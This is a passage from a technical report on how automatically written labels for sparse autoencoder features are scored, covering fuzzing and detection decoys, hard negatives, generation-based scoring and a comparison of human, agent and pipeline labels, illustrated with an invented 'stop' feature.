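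The later paper tests each label on 100 activating and 100 inactive passages, which suggests that the decoys now came from inactive text, although Paulo and colleagues don't say how they marked them. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, gives more detail about its own fuzzing score, *eleuther_fuzz*. That score uses the same numbers of passages and marks random tokens in the inactive ones, in the same proportion as in the activating ones. Neuronpedia's description links to the code library that Paulo and colleagues released, so they very probably marked inactive passages the same way.

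That library is now called delphi, and the forum post *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes it as the current standard for labelling SAE features. EleutherAI documents settings for both kinds of decoy. The default marks tokens in inactive passages, and an option named "active" marks inactive tokens in activating passages. The default was still the same in a version from late 2025.

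Where the decoys are placed can change what a score means. Suppose a feature is active on the quantities in recipes, its label is "recipes", and the scorer accepts any marked word in a recipe as a match. If the decoys are in activating passages, the scorer accepts every mark, right or wrong, and the label scores 0.5. If they are in inactive passages, few of which are recipes, the scorer rejects nearly all the decoys and the label scores about 1. The second test then measures little more than detection does. The 2024 decoys, placed in activating passages, are the better check on whether a label identifies the right word.

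### The "stop" labels under fuzzing

The scores below come from the invented corpus, not an experiment. The calculation assumes a perfect scorer, passages of 32 tokens with one marked token each, and no passage with more than one "stop". It also includes a much broader label, "verbs", assuming that every passage contains a verb and that one token in ten is a verb. All scores are balanced accuracies.

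| Label | Detection | Fuzzing, decoys in activating passages | Fuzzing, decoys in inactive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*stop* after *don't* or *can't*" (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "the word *stop*" (broad) | 0.999 | 1 | 0.99997 |
| "*stop* after *don't*" (narrow) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "verbs" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The broad label fits every correct mark, because the marked word is always "stop". It loses points only if a decoy mark lands on a "stop" that doesn't activate the feature. This can't happen in activating passages, where the only "stop" is the active one. Of the inactive passages, 0.19% contain the word, and the mark has to fall on that one token out of 32. The chance is therefore about 1 in 17,000 per decoy, which makes the broad label's penalty, already tiny in detection, 32 times smaller in fuzzing.

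Neither kind of decoy tests the condition "after *don't* or *can't*". The narrow label includes part of that condition, so a scorer using it rejects the correct marks in the 40 "can't stop" passages, and the label scores 0.80. The label "verbs" scores well above 0.80 on fuzzing, although its precision in the corpus is 0.0001.

Testing the condition would require decoys with a marked "stop" that follows neither word. If a share $h$ of the decoys were like this, the broad label would score $1-h/2$, so it would fall below the narrow label only if $h$ exceeded 40%. EleutherAI suggested two ways to make harder decoys from activating text. One replaces the active tokens with synonyms that don't activate the feature. The other has a language model write new context around the active tokens before marking them. The second method could turn "don't stop" into "the buses stop", though someone would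 have to run the new sentence through the original model to check that the feature doesn't activate.

### When the scorer accepts wrong marks

These calculations assume that the scorer rejects a mark on an irrelevant word, but in EleutherAI's 2024 work, which used Llama 3 70B as the scorer, it often didn't. EleutherAI inspected features by hand and found that fuzzing and detection largely agreed on correctly marked passages, but that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". EleutherAI thought the task might be too hard for the model, which it called concerning because the decoy tokens were random.

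If the scorer accepts a share $w$ of the decoys whatever the label, then

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of correct marks accepted} + 1 - w).$$

With $w = 0.6$, the broad "stop" label and the right label both score 0.70, and the narrow one scores 0.50. None of the broad label's 0.30 loss is due to its breadth. The decoys lower every score equally, so the ranking depends only on how many correct marks fit each label, which is recall. Someone who saw a score of 0.70 might suspect a poor label and add an alternative to it, even though the scorer caused the loss.

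Moving the decoys to inactive passages may have hidden this failure rather than fixed it. A scorer that ignores the brackets and judges the whole passage gets about 0.5 on the 2024 test, however good the label, because every passage there activates the feature. On the later test, the same scorer can do as well as it does on detection. Chen found that a scorer can often pass stored fuzzing tests without the label, which suggests another shortcut, since random marks may look odd.

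Later scorers rejected many decoys. The median label in the paper by Paulo and colleagues scored 0.76 on fuzzing, which is possible only if the scorer rejected at least 52% of the decoys. But the score still depends on which model does the scoring. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced the 70B model, the median for the same labels fell to 0.70.

### How far the scoring methods agree

Paulo and colleagues used five methods to score 800 labels for Gemma 2 9B features from four layers. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two methods rank the labels. Surprisal scoring, in the last row, tests whether the label helps a language model predict the text of activating passages more than the text of inactive ones.

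| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.73 | – | 0.44 |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | – |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

Fuzzing agrees best with simulation, which also depends on finding the right tokens. Detection agrees with the embedding score, which also compares whole passages, about as well as fuzzing agrees with simulation. Fuzzing and detection correlate at 0.73, so a label that scores well on one usually scores well on the other, but there can be many exceptions.

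In 2024, EleutherAI found no correlation between fuzzing and detection scores for labels written from randomly sampled passages. The change of decoys could explain part of the difference between the two studies. In the later study, both tests use inactive passages as decoys, so a scorer that recognises the topic can pass both. The studies also used different models and SAEs, and nobody seems to have rerun one set of labels with both kinds of decoy.

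Some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of simulation. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator on a subset of 100 features, simulation's correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and its correlation with detection rose from 0.31 to 0.38. These comparisons used activating passages from all ten deciles, a fairer sample for simulation than usual, so the 0.75 may not carry over to scores from top-and-random sampling.

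These results offer little reassurance about broad labels. Simulation, detection and fuzzing all drew their inactive text at random, so the broad label "the word *stop*" would score about 1 on all three. The correlations also compare labels across different features. Two methods can both score a label for dates above one for a muddled feature, but still rank two labels for the same feature differently, or both rank them wrongly.

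### Whether human raters would notice a broad label

People's ratings of labels could provide an independent check on these scores. EleutherAI cautions that the labels people find good could require different scoring metrics.

Whether raters would notice a broad label depends on which passages they see. If they see only activating passages, their ratings measure only recall, as Oikarinen and colleagues pointed out. Adding ten random inactive passages would hardly help, because there is a 98% chance that none contains "stop".

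A careful rater could still catch the error from activating passages alone, by noticing that "don't" or "can't" comes before "stop" every time. But the rater would have to notice this without being told to look for it, and "the word *stop*" looks like a good description until they do. The fuzzing prompt doesn't require a language model to look for such a pattern, only to check whether the marked words fit the label. If the active tokens are marked, a rater who only checks them against the label is doing much the same task as a fuzzing scorer, so the two could agree closely without either being sensitive to breadth.

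### High fuzzing with low detection

Paulo and colleagues recommend running both fuzzing and detection to check whether a scorer is right for the right reason. A label that scores well on fuzzing but badly on detection probably names the right words without making clear in which contexts they count. The linking-verbs label (0.90 on fuzzing, 0.43 on detection) and the invented label "verbs" (0.95 and 0.50) both show this pattern.

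The gap between detection and fuzzing scores is informative only if the word is common. Suppose a label names the right word but leaves out the context, and the word occurs once in a share $f$ of inactive passages. With one marked token per passage, the label scores $1 - f/2$ on detection and $1 - f/64$ on fuzzing, so the gap is a little under $f/2$. A gap of 0.1 requires a word that occurs in about a fifth of 32-token passages, roughly as common as "is" or "for". For "stop", the gap is 0.0009, which is too small to notice because chance alone moves a score based on 200 answers by about 0.03.

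A label can therefore score high on both tests and still omit a condition on the word's context, as "the word *stop*" does. Most content words are rare enough for this to happen.

Simulation checks more finely than fuzzing whether a label identifies the right words. One label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because simulation required predicting which part of the address was active and fuzzing didn't. A label can therefore pass fuzzing without specifying the exact active tokens, provided that random marks rarely fall on text similar to the active text.

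But a simulation score can also overstate a label's accuracy. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that is active on "plus", whose label, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation. In the sentence "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs", the simulator correctly predicted activation on "plus" alone. A literal reading of the label would also have predicted activation on "and". The simulator apparently applied a narrower meaning than the label's wording, which raised the label's score.

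### High detection with low fuzzing

A label that scores well in detection but poorly in fuzzing most likely describes the right passages but not the right words. With the "recipes" label, for example, a strict scorer could recognise the recipes in detection but reject a mark on "two" in fuzzing because the number two isn't itself a recipe.

Paulo and colleagues discuss a similar feature, though with different scores. Its label mentions verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate movement. It got 0.74 on the embedding score, because most activating passages mention motion, but only 0.04 on simulation. In one passage, the simulator predicted activation on "waited" and missed the real activation in "to close down". The label roughly captured the theme but gave little help in finding the tokens.

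Low fuzzing scores have other possible causes, and the separate error rates help to tell them apart. If the scorer rejects many correct marks, the label may leave out the active words, or it may cover most of them but fail the rule that every marked token must fit. Checking passages with a single marked token would separate these two cases. If the scorer instead accepts many decoys in passages that activate the feature, it may be ignoring the brackets. Rewriting the label to name the active words may not fix that, so a stronger scorer is the first thing to try.

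## Harder negatives and generated text as tests of a label's limits

Detection and fuzzing barely penalise "the word *stop*" because random inactive text seldom contains the word. Researchers can fix this by scoring labels on hard negatives, which are inactive passages that resemble the activating ones. They can also have a language model write new text to fit the label, then run that text through the original model to see whether the feature activates. Either method can make a broad label score lower than a narrow one. However, generated text never penalises a label for leaving out a trigger, which is a serious weakness.

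### How many hard negatives change the ranking

The calculation for fuzzing decoys carries over to detection. If a share $h$ of the inactive passages contain "stop" and the scorer is perfect, the broad label scores about

$$1-\frac{h}{2}.$$

The narrow label, "*stop* after *don't*", scores 0.80 whatever $h$ is, so it ties with the broad label at $h=0.4$. If every negative contains "stop", the broad label scores 0.50, the same as guessing.

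A narrow label with recall $R$ and no false matches loses $(1-R)/2$, so it ties with the broad label when the share of hard negatives is $h=1-R$. A narrow label that missed 10% of activations would score higher than the broad one once more than a tenth of the negatives were hard.

So the test's designer in effect decides which label scores higher. In the invented corpus, only 0.19% of inactive passages contain "stop", and 40% is about 210 times that share. But the reversal isn't an artefact, because F1 and correlation over the whole corpus also rank the narrow label first, and they involve no choice of negatives.

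### Where hard negatives come from

The simplest source of harder negatives is other features, since features with similar decoder directions often respond to related text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) takes its harder negatives from passages where the labelled feature is inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction is active. These negatives test the broad label well if the neighbour of the "stop" feature responds to bus stops, but if it responds to "quit" and "cease", the broad label correctly rejects every negative and still scores 1.

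McCann instead proposes choosing neighbours by Jaccard similarity, the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. For each neighbour, the scorer compares a text that activates only the labelled feature with one that activates only the neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer gives the first text the higher probability of activating the labelled feature. McCann calls this discrimination scoring and expects a label that fits both features equally well to score about 0.5.

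Suppose the SAE also has a feature for "stop" in song lyrics, whatever word comes before it. The texts that activate only the labelled feature are uses of "don't stop" and "can't stop" outside lyrics, and those that activate only the neighbour are other uses of "stop" in lyrics. If the first group contains the two phrases in the same proportions as the corpus and ties count as half, the broad label scores 0.50 against this neighbour and the narrow label 0.80, the same scores as when every negative contains "stop". But a feature for bus stops might never be active in the same text as the labelled feature. Its Jaccard similarity would then be zero, so the method would not select it, even though it would be a very useful source of negatives. McCann hasn't tried the method on any labels, but estimates that with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it costs about 32 times as much as a detection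 score.

McCann's alternative, which takes less work, divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns", which appears on 101 features in the hand-labelled set, would become 0.009. This measures how unusual a label is rather than how well it fits. An accurate label would lose half its score if a feature in another layer tracked the same thing, and a broad label could escape the penalty if it were trivially reworded.

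Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to ignore features with several triggers. For negatives, they look for sentences similar to the activating ones instead of looking for similar features. They find these negatives more effective at falsifying labels, and report that testing with them exposes biases in existing labelling methods.

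How hard a negative is also depends on whether it is close in meaning or in wording. For "we can't stop now", a negative close in meaning might be "we have to keep going", which the broad label correctly doesn't match, while one close in wording might be "we stop here for now", which it wrongly matches. A negative is hard for a label only if the label matches it, so the same set of negatives can be hard for one label and easy for another.

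Near misses are a third source of harder negatives. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests each label on 20 activating passages, 10 passages with zero activation and 10 near misses, where the activation peaks just below the threshold for counting as active. If the near misses for the "stop" feature were all inactive uses of "stop", $h$ would be 0.5 and the broad label would score 0.75.

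Near misses can also lower the right label's score. Suppose "can't stop" activates the feature more weakly than "don't stop", and the threshold falls between the two. The 20 activating passages would then all contain "don't stop", and the near misses could all contain "can't stop". The narrow label would score 1, and the label that names both phrases would score 0.75. These scores are correct if the threshold is the feature's own, because the feature is inactive below it. But if a researcher has set the threshold higher for convenience, the test gives a higher score to a label that omits a real trigger.

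Harder negatives are far from universal. *DECODE* (2026), which diagnoses failures in automatic labelling, still scores labels against randomly sampled inactive passages.

### What happens to real scores

Delisle and Tan mainly study a problem with how SAEs handle a few unusually large activations, but they also scored labels for features from eight language models on both kinds of negatives. For each feature, one model wrote a label based on up to ten of the most strongly activating passages and up to five from each quarter of the activation range. A different model then used the label to estimate the odds that each test passage activated the feature, and Delisle and Tan summarised these odds as an AUROC. They ran everything twice, with Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B swapping roles.

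The table gives mean AUROC for 100 randomly chosen features per model, from SAEs trained in the usual way.

| Model | Qwen explains: random negatives | Qwen explains: harder negatives | Mistral explains: random negatives | Mistral explains: harder negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
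| Pythia 6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

The score fell in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.04 and 0.16. Chance is 0.5, so for Gemma 2 9B with Qwen as explainer, the harder negatives removed nearly half of the margin above chance. The label and the activating passages are the same in both tests, so the drop means that the labels, as the scorer reads them, fit text near the feature much better than they fit random text.

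Harder negatives also remove some differences between models. With random negatives, labels for Gemma 2 9B features beat those for GPT-2 features by 0.08 or 0.06, depending on the explainer. With harder negatives, the two models are level. These averages fit at least two explanations. The Gemma labels may have identified the general topic more often but been no better at identifying which part of it activates the feature. Or, because the Gemma SAE has more features, a neighbour with a similar decoder direction may be a closer match and supply harder negatives.

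They also don't show which labels were broad. A label could score lower on harder negatives and also miss half of the feature's activations, and AUROC combines both errors in one number. The harder negatives didn't always lower the score, either. For the 100 features that mattered most to Qwen 2.5 7B's predictions, with Mistral as explainer, it rose from 0.586 to 0.625.

The choice of negatives can also change a conclusion about SAEs. Delisle and Tan retrained their SAEs after removing the single direction that accounts for most of the variance in a model's activations. With Mistral as explainer, retraining raised the score for GPT-2's most important features from 0.665 to 0.715 on random negatives, but not on harder ones, where the score went from 0.629 to 0.619. With Qwen as explainer, the score rose by a large amount on both kinds.

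### When every negative is hard

If all the negatives are hard, the test examples no longer resemble ordinary text. One could object that a label is meant to describe ordinary text, where occurrences of "stop" that don't activate the feature are rare, and that a score of 0.50 makes "the word *stop*" look as bad as a label drawn at random.

Worse, hard negatives can miss an even broader label. Suppose the label "any verb after *don't* or *can't*" matches 50,000 passages in the invented corpus, including all 100 that activate the feature, and none of the other 49,900 contain "stop". The table gives detection scores with a perfect scorer.

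| Label | Random negatives | Half contain "stop" | All contain "stop" | Precision in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "*stop* after *don't* or *can't*" (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "the word *stop*" (broad) | 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| "*stop* after *don't*" (narrow) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| "any verb after *don't* or *can't*" | 0.975 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.002 |

The last label is 25 times less precise than "the word *stop*", yet it gets a perfect score when every negative contains "stop". Those negatives test whether a label includes the condition about the preceding word, but not whether it includes the word itself. Catching both errors requires adding negatives in which a different word meets that condition, plus some random passages to catch mistakes nobody anticipated.

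A mixed set must be weighted before it can be used to estimate how a label performs on ordinary text. For example, a set might contain 50 inactive passages with "stop" and 50 without. The broad label matches all of the first group, which represents 1,900 passages in the corpus, and none of the second, which represents 998,000. Its estimated precision is therefore 100 correct matches out of 2,000, or 0.05, which equals its true precision. This estimate needs only 100 negatives, whereas a random sample would need about 1,600 to be fairly sure of including even one inactive passage with "stop".

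However, the weights magnify the scorer's mistakes. Each passage in the second group stands for nearly 20,000 others, so a single wrong acceptance would put the right label's precision at 0.005. Until scorers are almost perfect on easy text, reporting separate false-match rates for hard and random negatives is safer than combining them. The hard rate is useful for choosing between two labels, while the random rate sets a rough limit on how often either will be wrong in practice.

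### Labels that a program can check

Scorer mistakes don't matter when a program can apply the label. Gao and colleagues used token patterns, or n-grams, instead of English labels, so a program can compute each pattern's precision and recall exactly over a whole corpus, without sampling or weighting negatives.

In the running example, the pattern "don't stop" is the narrow label. Letting any token fill the first position turns it into the broad label, while instead adding "can't stop" as a second pattern gives the correct label. Each change to a pattern has a known effect on both errors, unlike a change to an English phrase.

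Patterns also make it easy to find hard negatives. If we replace the first position of "don't stop" with a wildcard and keep only the matches on which the feature is inactive, we get the 1,900 passages that detection almost never samples. One could use these to test an English label for the same feature, although none of the work on hard negatives described above seems to do this.

The method favours narrow labels because it builds patterns from passages it has already seen. It won't match "cannot stop" unless that phrase, or one that differs only in a freed position, appeared in the examples. The feature that Gao and colleagues report fits this tendency, since its patterns had much higher precision than recall. The counts are exact only for the patterns themselves, so if someone summarises twenty patterns as "refusals to stop", the precision of that phrase is unknown.

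### Text written from the label

Searching a corpus for text that matches an English label is slow, so many researchers have a language model write the text instead. In generation scoring, the language model writes passages that fit the label. The researcher runs these through the model that contains the feature, and the score is the share of passages that activate it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues used a version of this in 2023 to look for false matches in GPT-4's labels.

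Every generated passage matches the label, so the score estimates precision. If the model's sentences with "stop" resembled those in the invented corpus, the broad label would score 0.05. But the score depends on what the model tends to write. A model that often produces song lyrics might write "don't stop" in half of its sentences, and the same label would then score 0.50.

The narrow label scores 1, because every sentence with "don't stop" activates the feature. The label that also names "can't stop" scores 1 too, so the test doesn't distinguish them. EleutherAI used its version of the "stop" example to make this point. A writer who has only the narrow label has no reason to write "can't stop", so the test sentences never include the missing trigger.

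Making a label even narrower doesn't lower its generation score. "*Don't stop* in song titles" would score 1, as would a label that named a single song. Generation scoring therefore doesn't penalise missed activations, whereas a study in which raters see only activating passages can't detect false matches. An explainer could maximise its generation score by describing one example very exactly.

The obvious remedy is to combine the generation score with recall on activating passages from the whole activation range. If the generated text has the same distribution as the corpus, their harmonic mean is 0.095 for the broad label and 0.75 for the narrow one. These values equal the F1 scores over the whole corpus, but computing them requires reading far less text. The recall passages have to include weak activations, or the narrow label will score 1 on both measures.

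A writer can also look for missed triggers by writing text that doesn't fit the label but might activate the feature anyway. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write both this kind of counterexample and text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, for features that supposedly track reasoning. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) take a related approach with SAGE, an agent that forms several explanations of a feature and designs experiments to test them. Given the narrow label, such an agent might try "can't stop" and "won't stop". It would be less likely to guess that a feature labelled as tracking buffers also responds to Buffy.

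### Generated and natural text together

Puri and colleagues use both kinds of text in FADE. Three of its four measures concern the input text, and the fourth tests a feature's effect on the model's output.

Clarity compares the feature's activations on text written from the label with its activations on random passages from a natural corpus. The comparison text is natural because a model that has to avoid a concept tends to write oddly. With $p$ for the probability that a generated passage has a higher activation than a natural one,

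$$\text{clarity} = |2p-1|.$$

If ties count as half and the feature is never active on the natural passages, clarity equals the share of generated passages that activate the feature. For a typical SAE feature, clarity is therefore almost the same as a generation score.

Responsiveness and purity use natural passages, some with the highest activations and some from lower in the range. A language model rates whether each passage expresses the label clearly, partly or not at all, and both scores exclude the partial matches. Responsiveness applies the clarity formula to the remaining passages. Purity is average precision, with the feature's activation as the prediction and the label as the truth, so it falls when the feature is strongly active on text that the label doesn't cover. This report treats the label as the prediction and the activation as the truth, so in its terms low purity means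 low recall for the label, at least among strong activations.

The table applies these measures to the "stop" labels, assuming perfect ratings, 100 activating and 100 random inactive passages, and generated sentences that resemble the corpus.

| Label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*stop* after *don't* or *can't*" (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "the word *stop*" (broad) | 0.05 | about 1 | about 1 |
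| "*stop* after *don't*" (narrow), equal strengths | 1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| "*stop* after *don't*" (narrow), "can't stop" always weaker | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only clarity detects the broad label, and only the natural passages detect the narrow one. The label "belt" for the expression "under someone's belt" is a real example of the first pattern, with low clarity but high responsiveness and purity. Another of Puri and colleagues' examples has low responsiveness and purity because its label is too broad. The two cases are compatible because a broad enough label will match many of the weaker passages in a natural sample, while "belt" is too rare a word for that.

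The last row of the table shows a weakness in FADE. If a narrow label covers all of the strongest activations, every passage it matches ranks above every passage it doesn't, and all three measures are perfect. A label can therefore get perfect scores even if it misses the weakest 40% of a feature's activations.

Leaving out the partial matches also means that a vague label gets no penalty for its borderline cases. When GPT-4o rated passages against Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma features, it judged 19,716 to be clear matches and 24,766 to be partial ones, so the procedure discards more passages than it keeps as matches. There is a good reason to drop them, because partial matches are rated less consistently. GPT-4o mini, which did most of FADE's rating, gave the same rating as GPT-4o for 93% of the passages GPT-4o rated "not at all" but only 45% of those it rated as partial matches.

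FADE also found that, among labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, and worse purity. Selecting labels by simulation score therefore did not favour those that covered more of a neuron's strong activations.

### Features that skip suitable text

All of these tests lower a label's score when matching text doesn't activate the feature, even though the problem may be with the feature rather than the label. Suppose the corpus contained another 100 passages with "don't stop" or "can't stop", of the same kind as the first 100, but the feature was inactive on them. The best available label would have a precision and a generation score of 0.5. Its detection score would also be 0.5 if the hard negatives came from those extra passages, but it would still be about 1 with random negatives.

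Tian and colleagues measure this problem without using the label. They give GPT-4.1 mini 15 snippets that activate a feature, including the ten strongest available, and ask for ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. In early trials, they also put an automatically generated label in the prompt, and the new texts activated the features less often. The test wasn't designed to find broad labels, but it gave direct evidence of them when the researchers looked at samples and concluded that the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise.

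In a test of the method on an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features did well, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automatic interpretability test, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. Across all measured features, the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability score was only 0.24.

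The writer could instead have caused these failures, so Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a feature's activating examples without telling them where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. If people can't tell these two groups of texts apart, no short label is likely to separate them either.

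Tian and colleagues measured features that were more common than most. They required each feature to have at least 15 snippets, drawn from 2 million tokens, that still activated it after being cut to about 20 tokens. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled passed. The "stop" feature would be active about six times in that much text, so it would have been excluded. Average sensitivity was also lower in SAEs with more features, which suggests the problem could be worse among the rare features they had to exclude.

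Generating text from both the examples and the label would separate the two faults. If text written from the examples activates a feature 95% of the time and text written from the label does so 50% of the time, the label is too broad. If both figures are 50%, a better label probably won't help. Neither figure shows whether the feature has triggers missing from the examples. If all 15 examples contain "don't stop", the new texts will too, and the feature's sensitivity will be 1 whether or not it also responds to "can't stop".

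Some of the skipping comes from how SAEs work. In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest entries, a feature can drop out because others had slightly larger values. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often features in GPT-2 stayed active on a paraphrase of the original text. For features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the average fell from 0.645 at $k=32$ to 0.497 at $k=128$. The number of features in the SAE made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589.

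Raising $k$ also improved reconstruction accuracy, the usual measure of SAE quality, even as features became less dependable. Extra training that kept active features ranked above their closest competitors raised sensitivity on new text by about nine percentage points and changed reconstruction little.

Rewording is a harsh test for features that track exact words. If "don't stop" becomes "keep going", a feature that tracks the word "stop" should no longer activate. Huang, Jiang and colleagues accept that some rare features may track exact wording, so part of the measured loss may not be a fault in the feature. The rare features they measured are still far more common than the "stop" feature, and they left anything rarer out of the averages.

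In their results, 94.1% of the active features nearest the cutoff dropped out when the text was reworded, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. This is a problem for near-miss negatives in TopK SAEs, because a passage on which the feature just missed the top $k$ may differ from an activating passage only in what else the text contains. A label that matches such a passage will lose a point, and no rewording of the label could avoid this without also excluding passages that do activate the feature.

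## What labels become when they are written to score well

When researchers use a score to choose labels, revise them or train a model to write them, the labels tend to acquire whatever faults the score doesn't penalise. Parkhamchuk and Payne saw this in an agent they built to improve on the standard pipeline. They did the work in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI alignment research, and published it on the forum LessWrong.

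### Human, agent and pipeline labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne began with the labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's library, wrote for the first 50 features of a 16,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B. A good label had to cover most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two brief sentences, hold in edge cases, set clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen labels (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, which the researchers group together as poor sensitivity. Another seven described the input to features that are better explained by their effect on the output. Two were factually wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature active on tokens ending in "u", and three were unclear or too long. Seven out of 50 is a rough estimate, consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 26%, and it depends on the researchers' judgement.

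To address these failures, the agent could inspect passages from the whole activation range, write sentences to test a hypothesis, and turn the feature up or down while the model generated text. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote both the agent's labels and Delphi's, and also did the scoring. For comparison, human experts in interpretability wrote labels for the same features after testing prompts and steering the model on Neuronpedia. The table gives mean scores on 27 features.

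| Score | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The human labels' average score is 14 points below the agent's and 16 below Delphi's. The post's summary shows a larger gap, with 58% for the humans, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, because it compares the humans' detection score with the other two's averages.

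Nearly all of that gap comes from detection and fuzzing. On the embedding score, which doesn't require a language model to judge passages by the label, the human labels are within two points of the others. The human labels were apparently about the right topics, but the scorer couldn't use them to sort passages.

Part of the gap comes from detection testing only input text, rather than from breadth. A correct label for a feature's effect on output can easily fail such a test. For example, the human label for one feature was that it anticipates a next token related to applications. That label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they looked at are of this kind. If the human labels lost 30 points on each of four of the 27 features for this reason, that would explain about 4.5 points of the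 27-point gap in detection.

Features like these need a different test. In the one *SAEExplainer* uses, a judge reads a label and three sets of generated text, then picks the set that fits the label. One set is produced with the feature amplified and the other two with random other features amplified, so a judge who guessed would be right a third of the time. Choosing the test to suit the feature would remove the penalty on output labels, but someone would first have to sort the features correctly.

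### "So far", "thus far" and "to date"

One feature shows the problem with qualified labels especially clearly. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, which named "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far" and "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

Every passage that contains "so far" fits both labels. A scorer that applied the labels literally would therefore recognise at least as many activating passages with the human label as with Delphi's. The human label could lose points only on inactive passages that contain "thus far" or "to date".

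Suppose the human label is wrong and the feature doesn't respond to "thus far" or "to date". On the standard test, which uses equal numbers of activating passages and random inactive ones, the mistake would barely lower the score. Even if one inactive passage in a hundred contained either phrase, the score would fall by half a point rather than 38.5.

Another possibility is that the test contained few of the rarer triggers. A score of 97.5% implies that the scorer accepted at least 95% of the activating passages under Delphi's label. Either "thus far" and "to date" made up no more than 5% of those passages, or the scorer treated these phrases as equivalent to "so far". Either case would explain why the more complete label did not score higher, but the two labels should then have tied.

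The size of the loss suggests that the scorer caused it. A score of 59% means that the share of activating passages accepted and the share of inactive passages rejected add up to 1.18. If the scorer accepted at least 95% of the activating passages, it must also have accepted at least 77% of the inactive ones, perhaps because it looked for any "so" or "to". If it rejected every inactive passage, it accepted only 18% of the activating ones, although nearly all of them should have fitted the label. A scorer that applied the label literally would produce neither result. The label may still be wrong about "thus far" and "to date", but its score is not evidence of that. Running a few sentences with those phrases through the model would show whether it is wrong.

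A second case is harder to interpret. The human label for another feature, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, even though it had seemed accurate in manual tests. Reversing every detection answer would have given 69.5%, so the scorer's answers were probably not random. It associated the label with something more common in the inactive passages, but the score alone can't show whether the problem was the label or how the scorer interpreted it.

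Parkhamchuk and Payne's general explanation is that a feature's strongest activations often look clean, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. A label that covers the weaker ones needs qualifications, which confuse the scorer. The "so far" feature supports their claim that qualifications confuse the scorer. It is less certain that the human labels are better, because the experts wrote them to meet the same criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne judge them by.

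The study also covers only 27 features from one layer of one model, and it has not been peer reviewed. Labels in its own style may be easier for Claude Haiku 4.5 to apply, and a stronger scorer might handle qualifications better. Even with ordinary labels, Paulo and colleagues got lower fuzzing scores when they used a smaller model as the scorer.

### How the agent's labels came to resemble the pipeline's

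The agent sometimes did better than Delphi on features that Delphi had mislabelled. Delphi attributed one feature to the preposition "on", while the agent correctly identified nouns related to television. For a feature about recorded evidence, the agent wrote sentences about music videos and found that "video" alone didn't activate the feature. Tests like this reveal when a label is too broad. When the agent was wrong, its labels tended to be too specific, whereas Delphi's were "vaguely-correct" but broad.

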